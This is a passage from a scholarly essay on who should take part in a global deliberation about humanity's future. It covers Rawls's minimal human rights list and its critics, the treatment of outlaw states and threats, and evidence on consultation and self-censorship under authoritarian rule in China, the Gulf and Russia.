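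Rawls's list of human rights also omits full religious equality, and he describes arrangements like Kazanistan's as "liberty of conscience, though not an equal liberty". This is hard to reconcile with his endorsement of Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration, which forbid discrimination before the law, give men and women equal rights in marriage, and let people change their religion. Saudi Arabia abstained from the 1948 vote on the Declaration partly because of the provisions on marriage and conversion. Rawls says that the articles raise questions of interpretation, which leaves him some room, but anyone who applied them strictly would exclude peoples who meet the standard set by his own list.

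### Why it is so short

Human rights have three functions in Rawls's theory. A society must respect them to be decent. If it does, other peoples may not use force against it, or diplomatic and economic sanctions. And they limit how much peoples may differ from each other. The protection from force and sanctions does most to explain the length of the list:

1. If a government violates human rights, outsiders may have grounds for sanctions or, in grave cases, for war.
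2. Only very serious wrongs can justify such measures.
3. So only protections against very serious wrongs should count as human rights.

If freedom of the press were a human right in this sense, a government that closed a newspaper could lose some of its protection from outside interference.

Even for Rawls, a society such as a benevolent absolutism can be safe from interference without being a member of the Society of Peoples. He did not think respecting the human rights on his list was enough for membership, and it would be odd to make it enough for joining a global reflection.

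### Whether human rights are mainly about intervention

Cruft, in *Human rights as rights*, contrasts two ways of understanding human rights. "Political" conceptions, among which he counts those of Rawls, Beitz and Pogge, define human rights partly by their role in politics between states. On the older view, they are natural rights that people have simply because they are human, and international concern is only a consequence. On this view, the fact that outsiders should not go to war over the closing of a newspaper is no reason to drop press freedom from the list of human rights.

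Charles Beitz keeps the political approach but thinks Rawls described the role of human rights too narrowly. In *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), he defends a "practical conception", which starts from what governments, UN bodies and campaigners do when they appeal to human rights. In his account, states have the first responsibility for protecting people's urgent interests against predictable threats. If a state fails, outsiders have a reason to act, but they usually do something milder than invade, such as demanding reports, offering better trade terms, giving aid, supporting local campaigners, or changing their own policies that contribute to the problem.

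Beitz counts something as a human right if it protects an important interest, states are well placed to protect that interest, and a state's failure to do so is a suitable matter for international concern. A girl's right to go to school seems to meet these conditions. Few people would go to war to enforce it, but outsiders can pay for teachers and put pressure on a government that keeps girls out of school.

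The American philosopher James Nickel makes a similar objection in *Are Human Rights Mainly Implemented by Intervention?* (2006). He thinks human rights are mainly implemented in other ways, and that Rawls's list is too short because Rawls assumed intervention was the main way. Nickel's own theory begins with four claims that everyone has: to have a life, to lead that life, to be free from severe cruelty, and to be free from severe unfairness. People who are not allowed to speak freely or form associations have little room to lead their own lives, so the theory supports freedoms that Rawls omits. Nickel also argues that rights support one another. For instance, a ban on torture protects prisoners less if nobody is allowed to report on the prisons.

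In *Taking the Human out of Human Rights* (2006), Allen Buchanan objects to the basis of Rawls's list of human rights. Rawls presents these rights as necessary conditions of any system of social cooperation, while Buchanan thinks human rights should protect what people need for a minimally good life. The difference is large, since a society could respect every right Rawls names and still leave most of its women illiterate.

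Rawls could reply that this dispute is partly about words. He could call girls' schooling a requirement of justice while keeping the term "human rights" for the limits of sovereignty. But he and Beitz also disagree about practice, because Beitz regards inducements as an ordinary way of promoting human rights, whereas Rawls rules them out.

### Cohen on membership and democracy

In *Minimalism About Human Rights* (2004), Joshua Cohen defends *justificatory minimalism*, which means stating human rights without tying them to any one religion or philosophy. He rejects *substantive minimalism*, which limits human rights to protecting people's bodily security. Michael Ignatieff had argued that only a list this limited could win universal agreement.

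Cohen replies that toleration requires a list of human rights that each tradition could come to accept, perhaps after rethinking some of its teaching, not one that every tradition already accepts. The Catholic Church once taught that "error has no rights", but at the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s it found Catholic grounds for religious freedom. Before then, a list limited to rights that every tradition already accepted would have left out religious freedom.

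Cohen bases human rights on membership. A society treats someone as a member if it gives her good due consideration, both in how it makes decisions and in what it decides. She needs education and some economic security for this, as well as physical safety. But in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006), he denies that she has a human right to an equal vote:

1. Justice requires democracy in every country.
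2. Human rights are a more urgent standard to which all societies may hold each other, so people with different reasonable outlooks must be able to share it.
3. This standard secures membership, and a person can be a member of a society without being its equal citizen.
4. Democracy depends on the more demanding idea that all members are equals, with equal opportunities for political influence.
5. So democracy is a requirement of justice but not a human right.

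Cohen does require *collective self-determination*. The political process must represent the diverse interests and opinions of those who live under its laws, everyone must be able to dissent and appeal, and the government must normally explain its decisions in terms of the common good. Kazanistan could meet these conditions while keeping its official religion and its restrictions on who can hold office. Still, Cohen counts the rights to dissent, expression and conscience as human rights because people need them for self-determination. Rawls includes dissent in his consultation procedure but leaves free expression off his list of human rights.

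Peter (2015), in *A Human Right to Democracy?*, observes that many philosophers deny a human right to democracy because it would conflict with a people's right to choose its own constitution. Cohen's version of this position is vulnerable because he also says a theory of human rights should be broadly faithful to the Universal Declaration, and Article 21 of the Declaration calls for elections with universal and equal suffrage. He can answer that fidelity to most of the document is enough.

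The third step is more doubtful, because rulers whom nobody can vote out may stop considering their subjects' good. Cohen admits that terrible evils, such as the famine in China after the Great Leap Forward, have accompanied the absence of democracy. But China then also lacked the rule of law and a free press, so it is hard to know how much harm the absence of democracy did by itself. This is a fair point about the evidence, but people who cannot vote out their ruler still have to rely on the ruler's goodwill.

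### What a discussion needs

None of these lists was meant for a global reflection, so applying them to one takes some reconstruction. A list that limits intervention has to identify governments that have forfeited their protection. The organizers of a discussion would need to know something else, namely whether participants can say what they think and have been able to find out what is at stake. A person may have enough to eat, own her home and worship freely, and still be unable to do either. This suggests adding three *deliberative rights*:

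- *Information*: she can read the proposals, and what their critics in other countries say about them.
- *Speech*: she can discuss the proposals with her neighbours and tell the world that her government's delegates have misrepresented her.
- *Protection from reprisal*: the government may not punish her or her family for what she says.

The case of Cao Shunli shows why participants need protection from reprisal. Cao, a Chinese activist, had campaigned for citizens to contribute to the UN's review of China's human rights record. In September 2013, shortly before the review, Chinese police detained her at Beijing airport as she was leaving for human rights training in Geneva. China took part in the review without her. She fell seriously ill in custody and died the following March.

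*The human right to political participation* separates two problems about legitimacy. The first is when outsiders may interfere, which gives a reason to keep lists of human rights short. The second is how to justify the list itself, which favours including a right to political participation. The same argument applies to a global reflection. People affected by an entry rule could hardly be said to accept it if the police might arrest them for objecting, so they need deliberative rights to challenge any list, including one that contains deliberative rights.

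### The case against adding them

A decent people might complain that the extra rights are liberal rights under another name. Kazanistan's government already has to answer dissenters respectfully, which weakens this complaint. The complaint is stronger for dissent from the system itself, because Rawls says dissent must stay within the basic framework of a people's common good idea of justice. A right to speech would protect a Kazanistani who published a pamphlet against all religion, even though the pamphlet might fall outside that framework.

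Longer lists are also harder to apply. Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, argues for a minimal list partly because a theory of human rights should give determinate answers. Observers can usually agree on whether a country has slavery, but they would find it harder to agree on whether its journalists censor themselves out of fear. A powerful country could exploit that uncertainty to keep out a rival.

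The most serious problem with this condition would be the number of people whose governments could not attend. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, 74% of humanity, about 6 billion people, lived under autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. About 46% lived in electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but fall short on fairness or on freedom of speech and association. Another 28% lived in closed autocracies, which have no multiparty elections for the executive. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, partly because the United States had just dropped out of that category.

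If every autocracy failed the test for free speech, the remaining governments would represent about a quarter of humanity. That share could shrink, since Nord and colleagues found that freedom of expression had worsened over the previous decade in 44 countries and improved in 11.

These figures do not show how many people live in societies that are not decent. V-Dem classifies countries by their elections and the freedoms and legal limits on power that go with them, while decency depends on whether a society is peaceful, respects human rights and consults its members. Rawls calls Kazanistan decent, though it would presumably count as a closed autocracy, and a country with fair elections could fail to be decent by invading a neighbour.

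V-Dem does track some measures closer to Rawls's standard of decency. Over the same decade, torture became substantially worse in 33 countries, and leaders in 37 consulted a narrower range of people. These are trends, so they do not show how many governments would meet that standard. The figures also describe governments rather than people's beliefs, and many of the 6 billion may want democracy.

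It might be better to require the deliberative rights only within the reflection, rather than throughout a country. A government could send delegates if it let its people follow the proceedings and promised not to punish anyone for contributing. Many autocrats would find this easier to accept than a free press. The arrangement would have some strange results, since people who could safely criticize a plan for the galaxies might still be punished for complaining about the price of bread. The promise would also be difficult to enforce. In 1975, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included commitments on human rights. Soviet dissidents formed a group to monitor compliance, and the authorities sent its founder, Yuri Orlov, to a labour camp.

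The Helsinki case offers evidence both for and against making human rights a condition of entry. The Soviet Union's promise to respect human rights did not protect Orlov. But the Soviet Union would have failed any test for free speech, and if the other governments had excluded it from the negotiations for that reason, its dissidents would not have had the promise to cite.

### Four societies

Suppose a convener has to decide whether to admit four societies, and considers only the human rights list:

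- *Kazanistan* reserves high office for Muslims, but suppose it also has a free press and punishes nobody for criticizing the government, at home or abroad.
- *A rich monarchy* keeps everyone fed and safe, has fair courts and lets people of all faiths worship. The king consults nobody, blocks foreign news and dismisses teachers who criticize him.
- *A brutal democracy* has fair elections and a lively press, but its police torture prisoners from an ethnic minority.
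- *An unequal democracy* has free elections, free speech and no torture, but lets employers pay women less than men for the same job.

| Society | Rawls's list | Rawls's list plus deliberative rights | Full Universal Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanistan | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Rich monarchy | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded |
| Brutal democracy | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
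| Unequal democracy | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |

Rawls would exclude the monarchy because its subjects have no political role, so adding deliberative rights brings the list closer to his full standard of decency. Kazanistan's place is less secure than it appears in the table, because it would not meet the longer list's requirements if it jailed the man who wrote the pamphlet against religion.

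Requiring compliance with the full Declaration would exclude Kazanistan, which violates Article 21, and the unequal democracy, which violates Article 23. Real democracies would also have trouble meeting it. Article 24 promises paid holidays, which no federal law in the United States requires. The Declaration is, in its own words, "a common standard of achievement", which a country can work towards without having reached, so it makes more sense as a set of aims than as an entry test.

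The brutal democracy fails under every list, and excluding it seems right if only its government matters. But this would also shut out the minority whose members the police torture, who may have more reason than anyone to want a say in what becomes permanent. A convener could exclude the government and still hear from the minority if its members had a safe way to speak.

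## Outlaw states and unreasonable doctrines

The UN set a precedent for excluding a government while still hearing from people who live under it. In 1974, the General Assembly barred South Africa's apartheid government from taking part in its sessions and invited liberation movements that the government had banned, such as the African National Congress, to attend as observers.

A convener would have to decide separately about persons, doctrines and regimes. Many white South Africans once believed that God had separated the races. Someone who held this belief could speak in a global reflection even if nobody else would accept the belief as a basis for decisions and his government had no seat.

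### Containing doctrines at home

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that a democracy must contain doctrines that reject democratic freedoms, "like war and disease", but he does not explain what containing them involves. Pennanen's *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* distinguishes three approaches. Liberals could decline to argue with people who reject democracy. The state could suppress their ideas once they posed a clear and imminent danger. Or it could step in earlier, to stop such a danger from developing. Readers often attribute the second approach to Rawls, who thought that suppressing even subversive political speech partly suspends democracy.

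Jonathan Quong defends early action. He counts people as unreasonable if they reject the ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal citizens, or if they accept it but do not give it priority. Unreasonable citizens keep the normal rights of citizenship, so a racist can still vote and get a fair trial. But Quong thinks "there is no right to be unreasonable", meaning that these rights do not protect the pursuit of unreasonable aims. In the 3:16 AM interview, he likens a neo-Nazi march to theft by someone who thinks the victims' interests do not matter.

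Quong would restrict politically active groups more often than reclusive ones like the Amish, who pose little threat to a democracy. He would still consider restricting illiberal schooling in a reclusive community, because it may stunt the children's capacity for justice.

Steiner argues in *Unreasonableness and Rights* that Quong gives the wrong reason for these restrictions. The state may forbid conduct because it violates someone's rights, not because it is unreasonable. This makes the march a harder case than the theft, since a thief violates his victim's property rights and it is less clear which right a marcher violates. Suppression can also backfire. Pennanen cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that people who discuss their views only with the like-minded often become more extreme. Both points favour letting people defend unreasonable doctrines in a global reflection,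 as long as they do not threaten anyone.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (1995) objects more fundamentally that power shapes every social order, and that liberals such as Rawls and Charles Larmore overlook this when they imagine reasonable people reaching a consensus that excludes nobody. They have already excluded some people by calling them unreasonable. In her view this is a political decision, but liberals present it as a requirement of reason and morality, which they can easily do because they also define "reasonable".

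Mario Cunningham replies that Mouffe overlooks the importance of dissent in Rawls's idea of public reason. Rawls does let citizens dispute almost any law, but only within limits that the excluded had no part in setting, so Cunningham's reply does not answer her main point. Mouffe does not want to admit everyone either, since her own theory of democracy lets opponents interpret liberty and equality differently but requires them to accept both. Her objection is therefore a better argument for being honest about exclusion than for ending it. Whoever kept a doctrine or a government out of a global reflection would have to take responsibility for the decision, give reasons for it and let others reopen it.

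### What outlaw states may face

Outlaw states, in Rawls's sense, wage aggressive war or violate human rights. His historical examples include early modern Spain and France, which were among the best organized and most economically advanced societies of their day. A liberal democracy would also become an outlaw state if it fought a war to gain wealth or natural resources.

Liberal and decent peoples do not have to tolerate outlaw states, but they do not have to attack them either. They can expose these states' cruelties in a public forum such as the United Nations. Rawls doubts that criticism alone will be enough, so he also lets them refuse outlaw states economic assistance or membership in profitable arrangements. He allows forceful sanctions and intervention only in grave cases, and leaves the choice between these measures to political judgement. The long-term aim is for the outlaw state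 to reform and join the Society of Peoples.

Rawls distinguishes a regime from its people even in wartime. He holds that the leaders and officials who willed an unjust war are criminals, but that civilians are not responsible for it, even if they supported it enthusiastically, because they did not start it and state propaganda often misled them. He says much the same of ordinary soldiers, whom the state may have conscripted and indoctrinated. By this reasoning, the subjects of an outlaw state should not lose their part in a global reflection because of what their rulers did.

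*Decent Peace, Stability and Justice* (Förster 2012) discusses Henry Shue's proposal to distinguish outlaw states that attack their neighbours from those that abuse only their own people. The distinction would be useful to a convener because an aggressive state could wreck the reflection for everyone, while the main problem with a state that abuses only its own people is that its delegates cannot credibly speak for them.

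### Societies that are neither members nor outlaws

Rawls leaves benevolent absolutisms, such as the rich monarchy in the entry test above, outside the Society of Peoples but safe from sanctions. Other peoples have no duty to assist them.

Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, finds it awkward that Rawls wants the Society of Peoples to grow but gives its members no way to put pressure on a benevolent absolutism, which could probably accept all eight of his principles but doesn't consult its people. Huseby thinks that admitting such states would strain liberal toleration, so he would make a meaningful political role a human right. Benevolent absolutisms would then violate human rights, and other peoples could justifiably impose sanctions on them. This makes the theory tidier, but it lets other peoples use pressure that Rawls reserved for much worse governments against a state that protects its subjects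 and harms nobody abroad.

The problem may seldom arise in practice. Förster looked for real examples of Rawls's types of society and identified Oman, Qatar and Singapore as decent. She thinks benevolent absolutisms are unlikely to exist, because the states that failed her decency test did so on human rights.

Burdened societies are not aggressive, and Rawls blames their troubles more on political culture than on a lack of resources. He contrasts Japan, which has few resources and prospered, with Argentina, which has many and struggled. He also cites Amartya Sen's work on four famines, including Bengal's in 1943. Sen found that food production had not fallen far enough to make famine inevitable, and that the main failure was in how governments distributed the available food.

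Other peoples owe burdened societies help, which may include advice as well as money. They may not use force, but they may make their help conditional on respect for women's human rights. A burdened society has done nothing to deserve exclusion from a global reflection, and its people may need help to take part. Förster notes that a weak state may also violate human rights or fail to prevent others from doing so. She thinks assistance could work better than force if the state's government shows some good will.

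### The risk of leaving a powerful state out

Excluding a small outlaw state might do the other participants little harm, but a powerful one would have reasons to resist. If its rulers expected everyone else to settle humanity's future without them, they would want to act before the others finished. They could skip safety tests in a race to build more capable AI, sabotage their rivals' data centres, or start a war while they still had a chance of winning it. The participants might then hurry too, for fear of losing the race.

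Isolated states have done comparable things. In 1922, Germany and Soviet Russia, both outside the League of Nations, signed a treaty at Rapallo. Germany later secretly trained pilots and tank crews on Soviet soil, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while it was shut out of the UN General Assembly, and President F. W. de Klerk later named the country's isolation as one of the reasons.

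But inclusion doesn't reliably prevent this. Germany joined the League in 1926 and kept its secret training schools until 1933. Japan had a permanent seat on the League's council when it invaded Manchuria in 1931.

### How threats can ruin a compromise

A powerful state could also use its place in the reflection to demand concessions. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that threats could spoil the trade between value systems in which they place their hopes. A trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards. Someone making a threat says they will do something the victim hates unless the victim gives in. Even a victim who gives in will probably think the world would have been better if the threatener had never existed, as will one who refuses.

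In an invented example, two groups each own 50 galaxies. The first cares only about whether conscious beings are happy or suffer, and counts a galaxy of happy beings as +1 and a galaxy of suffering beings as −100. The second wants monuments and does not care who lives among them. It lets happy beings live in 30 of its galaxies in exchange for building materials. It then threatens to fill one other galaxy with suffering beings unless the first group gives up 20 of its own galaxies of happy beings to be used for more monuments.

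| What happens | Value to the first group |
|---|---|
| The groups never trade | 50 |
| They trade and nobody makes a threat | 80 |
| They trade, and the first group gives in | 60 |
| They trade, the first group refuses, and the second carries out its threat | −20 |

The first group does better by giving in if it believes the second is more than 20% likely to carry out the threat. If it refuses and the chance is 30%, the expected value is 80 minus 30, or 50, so the threat has cancelled the whole benefit of trading. Doing this would take only one galaxy in a hundred.

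The result depends on how heavily the first group weighs suffering. If it counted a galaxy of suffering as only −1, the threat would hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and that some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce. They also fear that people with the right values would be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried a threat out. They think preventing threats is worth giving up a lot for, but doubt that all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably did so. They admit they have not studied the subject closely. Little public work on threats exists, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

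This is a weaker argument for exclusion than it seems, because the monument builders could make the same threat without taking part in the reflection. Including them becomes dangerous when they have a veto, or when the other participants want an agreement so much that they will make concessions to get it. The argument also does not apply to everyone whose plans horrify others. A people that wants to farm animals on other planets because it likes meat is pursuing its own way of life. It would be making a threat only if it planned the farms in order to win concessions for giving them up.

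### Evidence from peace negotiations

Mediators in civil wars have long had to decide whether to negotiate with armed groups that commit atrocities. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter studied 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. Walter argues that civil wars are harder to settle because rebels who disarm put themselves at the government's mercy. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power promised to enforce the terms, whatever the parties' goals or ideology, and usually failed otherwise. But there were few cases of either kind, and outside powers may have preferred to guarantee settlements that already looked likely to last.

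In *Partial Peace* (2008), the political scientist Desirée Nilsson compared post-Cold War peace settlements signed by every rebel group with those that left some groups out. She found that the excluded groups often kept fighting, but that this did not make the groups that had signed more likely to return to war. In *Anchoring the Peace* (2012), she found that, of 83 agreements, those that included civil society, such as religious bodies and women's groups, were 64% less likely to fail. This is some evidence for hearing from a regime's subjects as well as its rulers.

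*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), by the American political scientist Stephen Stedman, compares parties that tried to wreck peace agreements. In Mozambique, donors paid the rebel movement Renamo to become a political party, and it contested the 1994 election instead of returning to war. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi took part in the 1992 election, lost, and resumed fighting. Cambodia held an election in 1993 without the Khmer Rouge, which had signed the peace agreement but refused to disarm, and the movement later collapsed. Rwanda's 1993 agreement left an extremist Hutu party out of the transitional government but included the ruling party, and members of both helped carry out the genocide the following year.

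Stedman concluded that mediators can satisfy a party with limited demands but have to defeat or sideline one that wants total power. This advice is sensible, but mediators often find it hard to tell which kind of party they are dealing with until it has acted.

Walter's finding is the hardest to apply to a global reflection, because no outside power could guarantee an agreement among all of humanity. The excluded rebels Nilsson studied could rarely destroy the parties that had made peace without them, whereas an excluded state with advanced AI might be able to. Negotiators can also try again after a failed peace, as Angolans did until their war ended in 2002, but lock-in could not be undone. These wars were mostly about who would govern a country, so they provide little evidence on whether including people with unreasonable doctrines changes their minds.

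### Three policies

A global reflection could treat an outlaw regime in at least three ways.

| Policy | What it asks of the regime | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion until reform | End its aggression and abuses before it enters | The existing participants |
| A voice without a vote | Follow the rules of debate and make no threats | Whoever chairs the debate |
| Full inclusion under security guarantees | Accept inspections and limits on its most dangerous AI systems | Inspectors whom all parties accept, including the regime |

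Excluding a regime until it reforms gives it the strongest incentive to change if it needs what the other participants can offer. Exclusion works less well against a state rich enough to do without them. The participants would also be judging a rival, and Mouffe would expect them to present their own interests as principled reasons.

Giving a regime a voice but no vote would require much less. The regime could answer its critics, and others might learn early on what it fears. That could be enough for a weak state, but it would not protect a powerful one from decisions it could not block.

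Full inclusion offers that protection in return for inspections, which the other participants would also have to accept. It would also give torturers a vote on the future of the people they torture. Participants could avoid this by keeping a security agreement separate from the agreement on values. Every state able to close off the future would join the security agreement, promising not to do so and letting the others check. An outlaw regime could sign it without getting a vote on questions of value. The regime might then threaten to leave unless it got a vote, so the other participants would need to decide in advance to refuse and prepare in case it left.

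## Consultation and deliberation under authoritarian rule

If an outlaw regime is excluded from votes on values, everyone else still needs a way to learn what its subjects want. The same problem arises with milder governments. Rawls trusts decent peoples to consult their members, while cosmopolitans want each person to speak for herself. Both approaches work only if people living under rulers they cannot remove say what they think when asked. Research in China, the Gulf monarchies and Russia suggests that they often speak candidly about roads and sewers, but much less often about who should rule.

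### Authoritarian deliberation

*Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) treats deliberation as distinct from democracy, though people tend to think of it as a part of democracy. Democracy includes people in decisions by giving them powers such as votes and rights, while deliberation is communication in which people influence each other by persuasion. A ruler can therefore keep the power to decide and still let other people's arguments change his mind, which He and Warren call *authoritarian deliberation*.

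*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017), an updated version of the argument, does not count influence as persuasion if it comes from threats, payments, deceit, or sanctions based on tradition or religion. For example, residents have deliberated with a mayor if they convince him that a new bus route is a mistake, but not if he drops the route because he fears a riot.

He and Warren give several reasons why rulers might want this. Subordinates hide bad news from superiors they fear, and consultation brings some of it out. Consultation can also draw discontent into meetings that the ruling party controls, protect officials from accusations of corruption, and spread the blame for painful decisions. A Chinese legal database held 193 official documents on public hearings for 2001 and 1,833 for 2010, and the yearly number stayed above 1,400 through 2016, even as President Xi Jinping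 tightened political control.

The topics have become more serious too. At a workshop in Beijing in 2005, Baogang He proposed that citizens' juries examine petitions against the authorities, and officials dismissed the idea as "too idealistic". By 2014, petitioners in the city of Haining could choose jurors from a pool of a hundred. But political elites still decide which subjects people may discuss, and at which level of government.

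Consultation might eventually make China more democratic, because people who get used to being heard may come to expect it. Baogang He and Mark Warren think consultation is more likely to strengthen the Communist Party in the short term, and they know of no country that has become democratic in this way.

### The Zeguo poll

In 2005 the officials of Zeguo, a township in eastern China, had plans for thirty building projects that would cost 137 million yuan, but could raise only about 40 million. They let a sample of residents choose between the projects through a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they have had the chance to discuss a question. Fishkin, He and colleagues (2010), in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place*, describe how it worked:

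1. The organizers drew 275 names at random from a household registration list and offered a fee of 50 yuan, about $6. On the day, 257 people came, and 235 of them completed the final questionnaire.
2. For one day, participants met in sixteen small groups led by schoolteachers, who had learned not to reveal their own opinions. Between these meetings they questioned panels of experts.
3. They rated each project in confidential questionnaires, before and after the discussions.
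4. The township's leaders had promised to fund whichever projects rated highest at the end.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for sewage treatment rose from 0.83 to 0.92. The rating for the second stage of Wenchang Park, a square its promoters thought would improve the town's image, fell from 0.52 to 0.35. Projects tended to gain support if they would benefit the whole township rather than a few villages (the correlation was 0.66). Richer participants did not seem to dominate, since on eight of the ten types of project the sample moved away from the views that business owners and merchants had held at the start.

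The local congress approved the results, and the government built the twelve top-rated projects and no others. Jiang Zhaohua, the township's party secretary, had not expected sewage projects to rate so highly. He said he gave up some power over the decision but gained more back, because residents saw the choice as legitimate.

This went further than Rawls requires in one respect, since the rulers of Kazanistan only have to weigh what they hear, but it fell short in others. Officials had designed all thirty projects. Two-thirds of the participants were men, because each household had some say in who took part. Zeguo had about 120,000 migrants, as many as its permanent residents, and a local registration list would normally leave them out.

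The findings also call for some caution because Fishkin and colleagues helped prepare the questionnaires and briefing materials, so they were partly evaluating their own work, and they had no control group. Even after the discussions, participants averaged only 42% correct on four factual questions, up from 31% before.

Zeguo is good evidence that people with little schooling can deliberate well in a one-party state, since only about a fifth of the participants had finished high school. It is weak evidence about whether they would be as frank about the party, because they were choosing between public works such as sewers and parks, and didn't risk prison by stating a preference.

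### China's national legislature

China's National People's Congress, with nearly 3,000 deputies, is closer in form to Rawls's consultation hierarchy, in which rulers must hear every group through its own members and answer dissenters. Rawls did not apply these requirements to real institutions, so comparing them with the Congress or the Gulf councils goes beyond what he wrote.

According to Manion's *Authoritarian Parochialism*, party-led committees vet the candidates for China's congresses, and the rules prohibit campaigning. Voters elect only the township and county congresses. Above the county level, each congress is chosen by the congresses one level below it. Quotas bring in ethnic minorities and other groups, but *On the Composition of the Deputies in the National People's Congress* (Zhao 2012) finds that government officials remain overrepresented.

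According to the official account in China Daily's *How NPC deputies perform duties in accordance with law* (2026), deputies carry out inspections between sessions and pass on their constituents' opinions. Some take this seriously, such as Zhu Guoping, a Shanghai deputy who organizes visits to hundreds of families before she writes her proposals. Truex, in *Making autocracy work*, calls the system "representation within bounds", in which the party encourages deputies to reflect their constituents' needs, but only on non-sensitive issues.

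Local officials can also be responsive within those bounds. Researchers sent over 1,200 realistic appeals to Chinese local governments and found these governments about as responsive as similar institutions in democracies.

The Congress partly meets Rawls's guidelines on practical matters. It includes members of many groups, and ministries must reply to deputies' suggestions. It fails to meet them on sensitive matters, because a group cannot choose a spokesman whom the party rejects. China's constitution protects deputies from prosecution for what they say and how they vote at Congress meetings, but a party-led committee can leave a critic off the next list of candidates. In March 2018 the deputies voted 2,958 to two, with three abstentions, to remove the two-term limit on China's presidency.

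### Councils in the Gulf

Rawls might have thought the Gulf monarchies, which have an Islamic tradition of consultation, were more like Kazanistan. Förster looked for real societies that fit Rawls's idea of a decent society, and counted Oman and Qatar among them.

Saudi Arabia's king appoints all 150 members of his consultative council. The council has included women since 2013, but only a handful of people from the Shia minority. It can propose laws and question ministers. If it disagrees with the cabinet, the king decides, and he does not have to explain his decision to the council. This falls short of Rawls's guidelines, under which dissenters who protest again should get a fuller answer.

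Omanis elect their consultative council. In August 2013 Talib al-Maamari, an elected member, joined residents of his district who were protesting against pollution from an industrial port. The police arrested him, and the courts sentenced him to four years in prison. Rawls allows a government to reject an objection after hearing it, but a government that jails a representative for pressing one has stopped consulting him. One case doesn't settle how to classify a country, but this one makes Förster's verdict on Oman seem too favorable.

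In 2021 Qatar held its first national election for its council, filling 30 of the 45 seats. The law prevented many naturalized citizens from voting, and some members of a large tribe protested. No woman won a seat. In 2024 the emir said that the contest had set families and tribes against each other, and voters in a referendum approved a return to appointment. Rawls would not object to appointment as such, since he does not require decent peoples to hold elections. The status of foreigners, who make up roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar, is a harder question for his theory. Rawls wants every member of a people to belong to a group that the government consults, but he does not say whether a foreigner who has worked in Qatar for twenty years is a member of the people.

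Kuwait's assembly was much stronger than the others and could force ministers out. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb compared it with the weak advisory council of the United Arab Emirates. He argued that Kuwait's assembly made the government protect citizens' salaries and public jobs, while the Emirates' rulers were freer to favour business. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended the assembly for up to four years. Rawls does not explain what would stop the rulers of Kazanistan from doing the same.

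### What people do not say

When asked directly in surveys, Chinese citizens report very high support for their government. To find out how many are hiding their real views, researchers use *list experiments*. They split a sample at random, give one half a list of harmless items and the other half the same list plus one sensitive item, and ask each person how many items they agree with, but not which ones. In a Russian example from January 2015, people given a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people given the same list plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81% supported Putin.

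Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users soon after the vote on term limits in 2018.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree according to the list experiment | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| I trust my local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| I support removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |

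The figures for the term limit leave out neutral answers, and the margin of error is wide enough that a small majority could have supported the change. Even so, the public was clearly far less united than the 2,958 deputies.

Other estimates vary widely. Wenfang Tang's face-to-face survey of 2012–13 found a gap of only 4 points for trust in the central government, while *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found gaps of 16 to 22 points on questions about the regime. Two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, put support for the leadership and the political system between 50% and 70%, compared with around 90% from direct questions. The share who said fear of repression kept them from protesting rose from 8% to nearly 40%.

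List experiments have a serious weakness of their own, because people seem to undercount as lists get longer. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) call this *artificial deflation*. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, they found that 84% of Russians said they supported Putin in June 2022 when asked directly, against 63% in a list experiment. But support for Fidel Castro, whom Russians can presumably praise or criticize without danger, fell too, from 54% to 40%, and to 23% with a different type of list. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested.

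A 14-point gap in China could therefore be entirely an artefact. However, Nicholson and Huang used the same harmless items for both levels of government, so deflation alone would probably have lowered the two results by more similar amounts. The larger gap for the central government suggests that some people were hiding distrust of it. Fear may not be the only reason, because people who care more about making a good impression overstated their trust in it more.

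In most of the authoritarian countries covered by the World Values Survey, people skip questions about their government about as often as people in democracies do. China is one of the exceptions, where people skip them more often. The harshest governments do not allow such surveys at all.

Group discussion could be harder than a survey because participants also have to worry about each other. *Reputational Self-Censorship* examines people on a Chinese question-and-answer site who withhold their views for fear of social pressure from fellow citizens. Over half of the respondents to a survey in *How Citizen Reporting Makes Censorship Popular in China* said they had reported online content to the censors.

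Censorship also affects what people honestly believe. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for getting around China's internet controls. Access alone had little effect, because few students used it to read foreign news. When the researchers also encouraged them to read it, many kept reading it and became better informed and more critical of the government. A convener who only unblocked the relevant websites would probably change little.

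### Global assemblies and forums on AI

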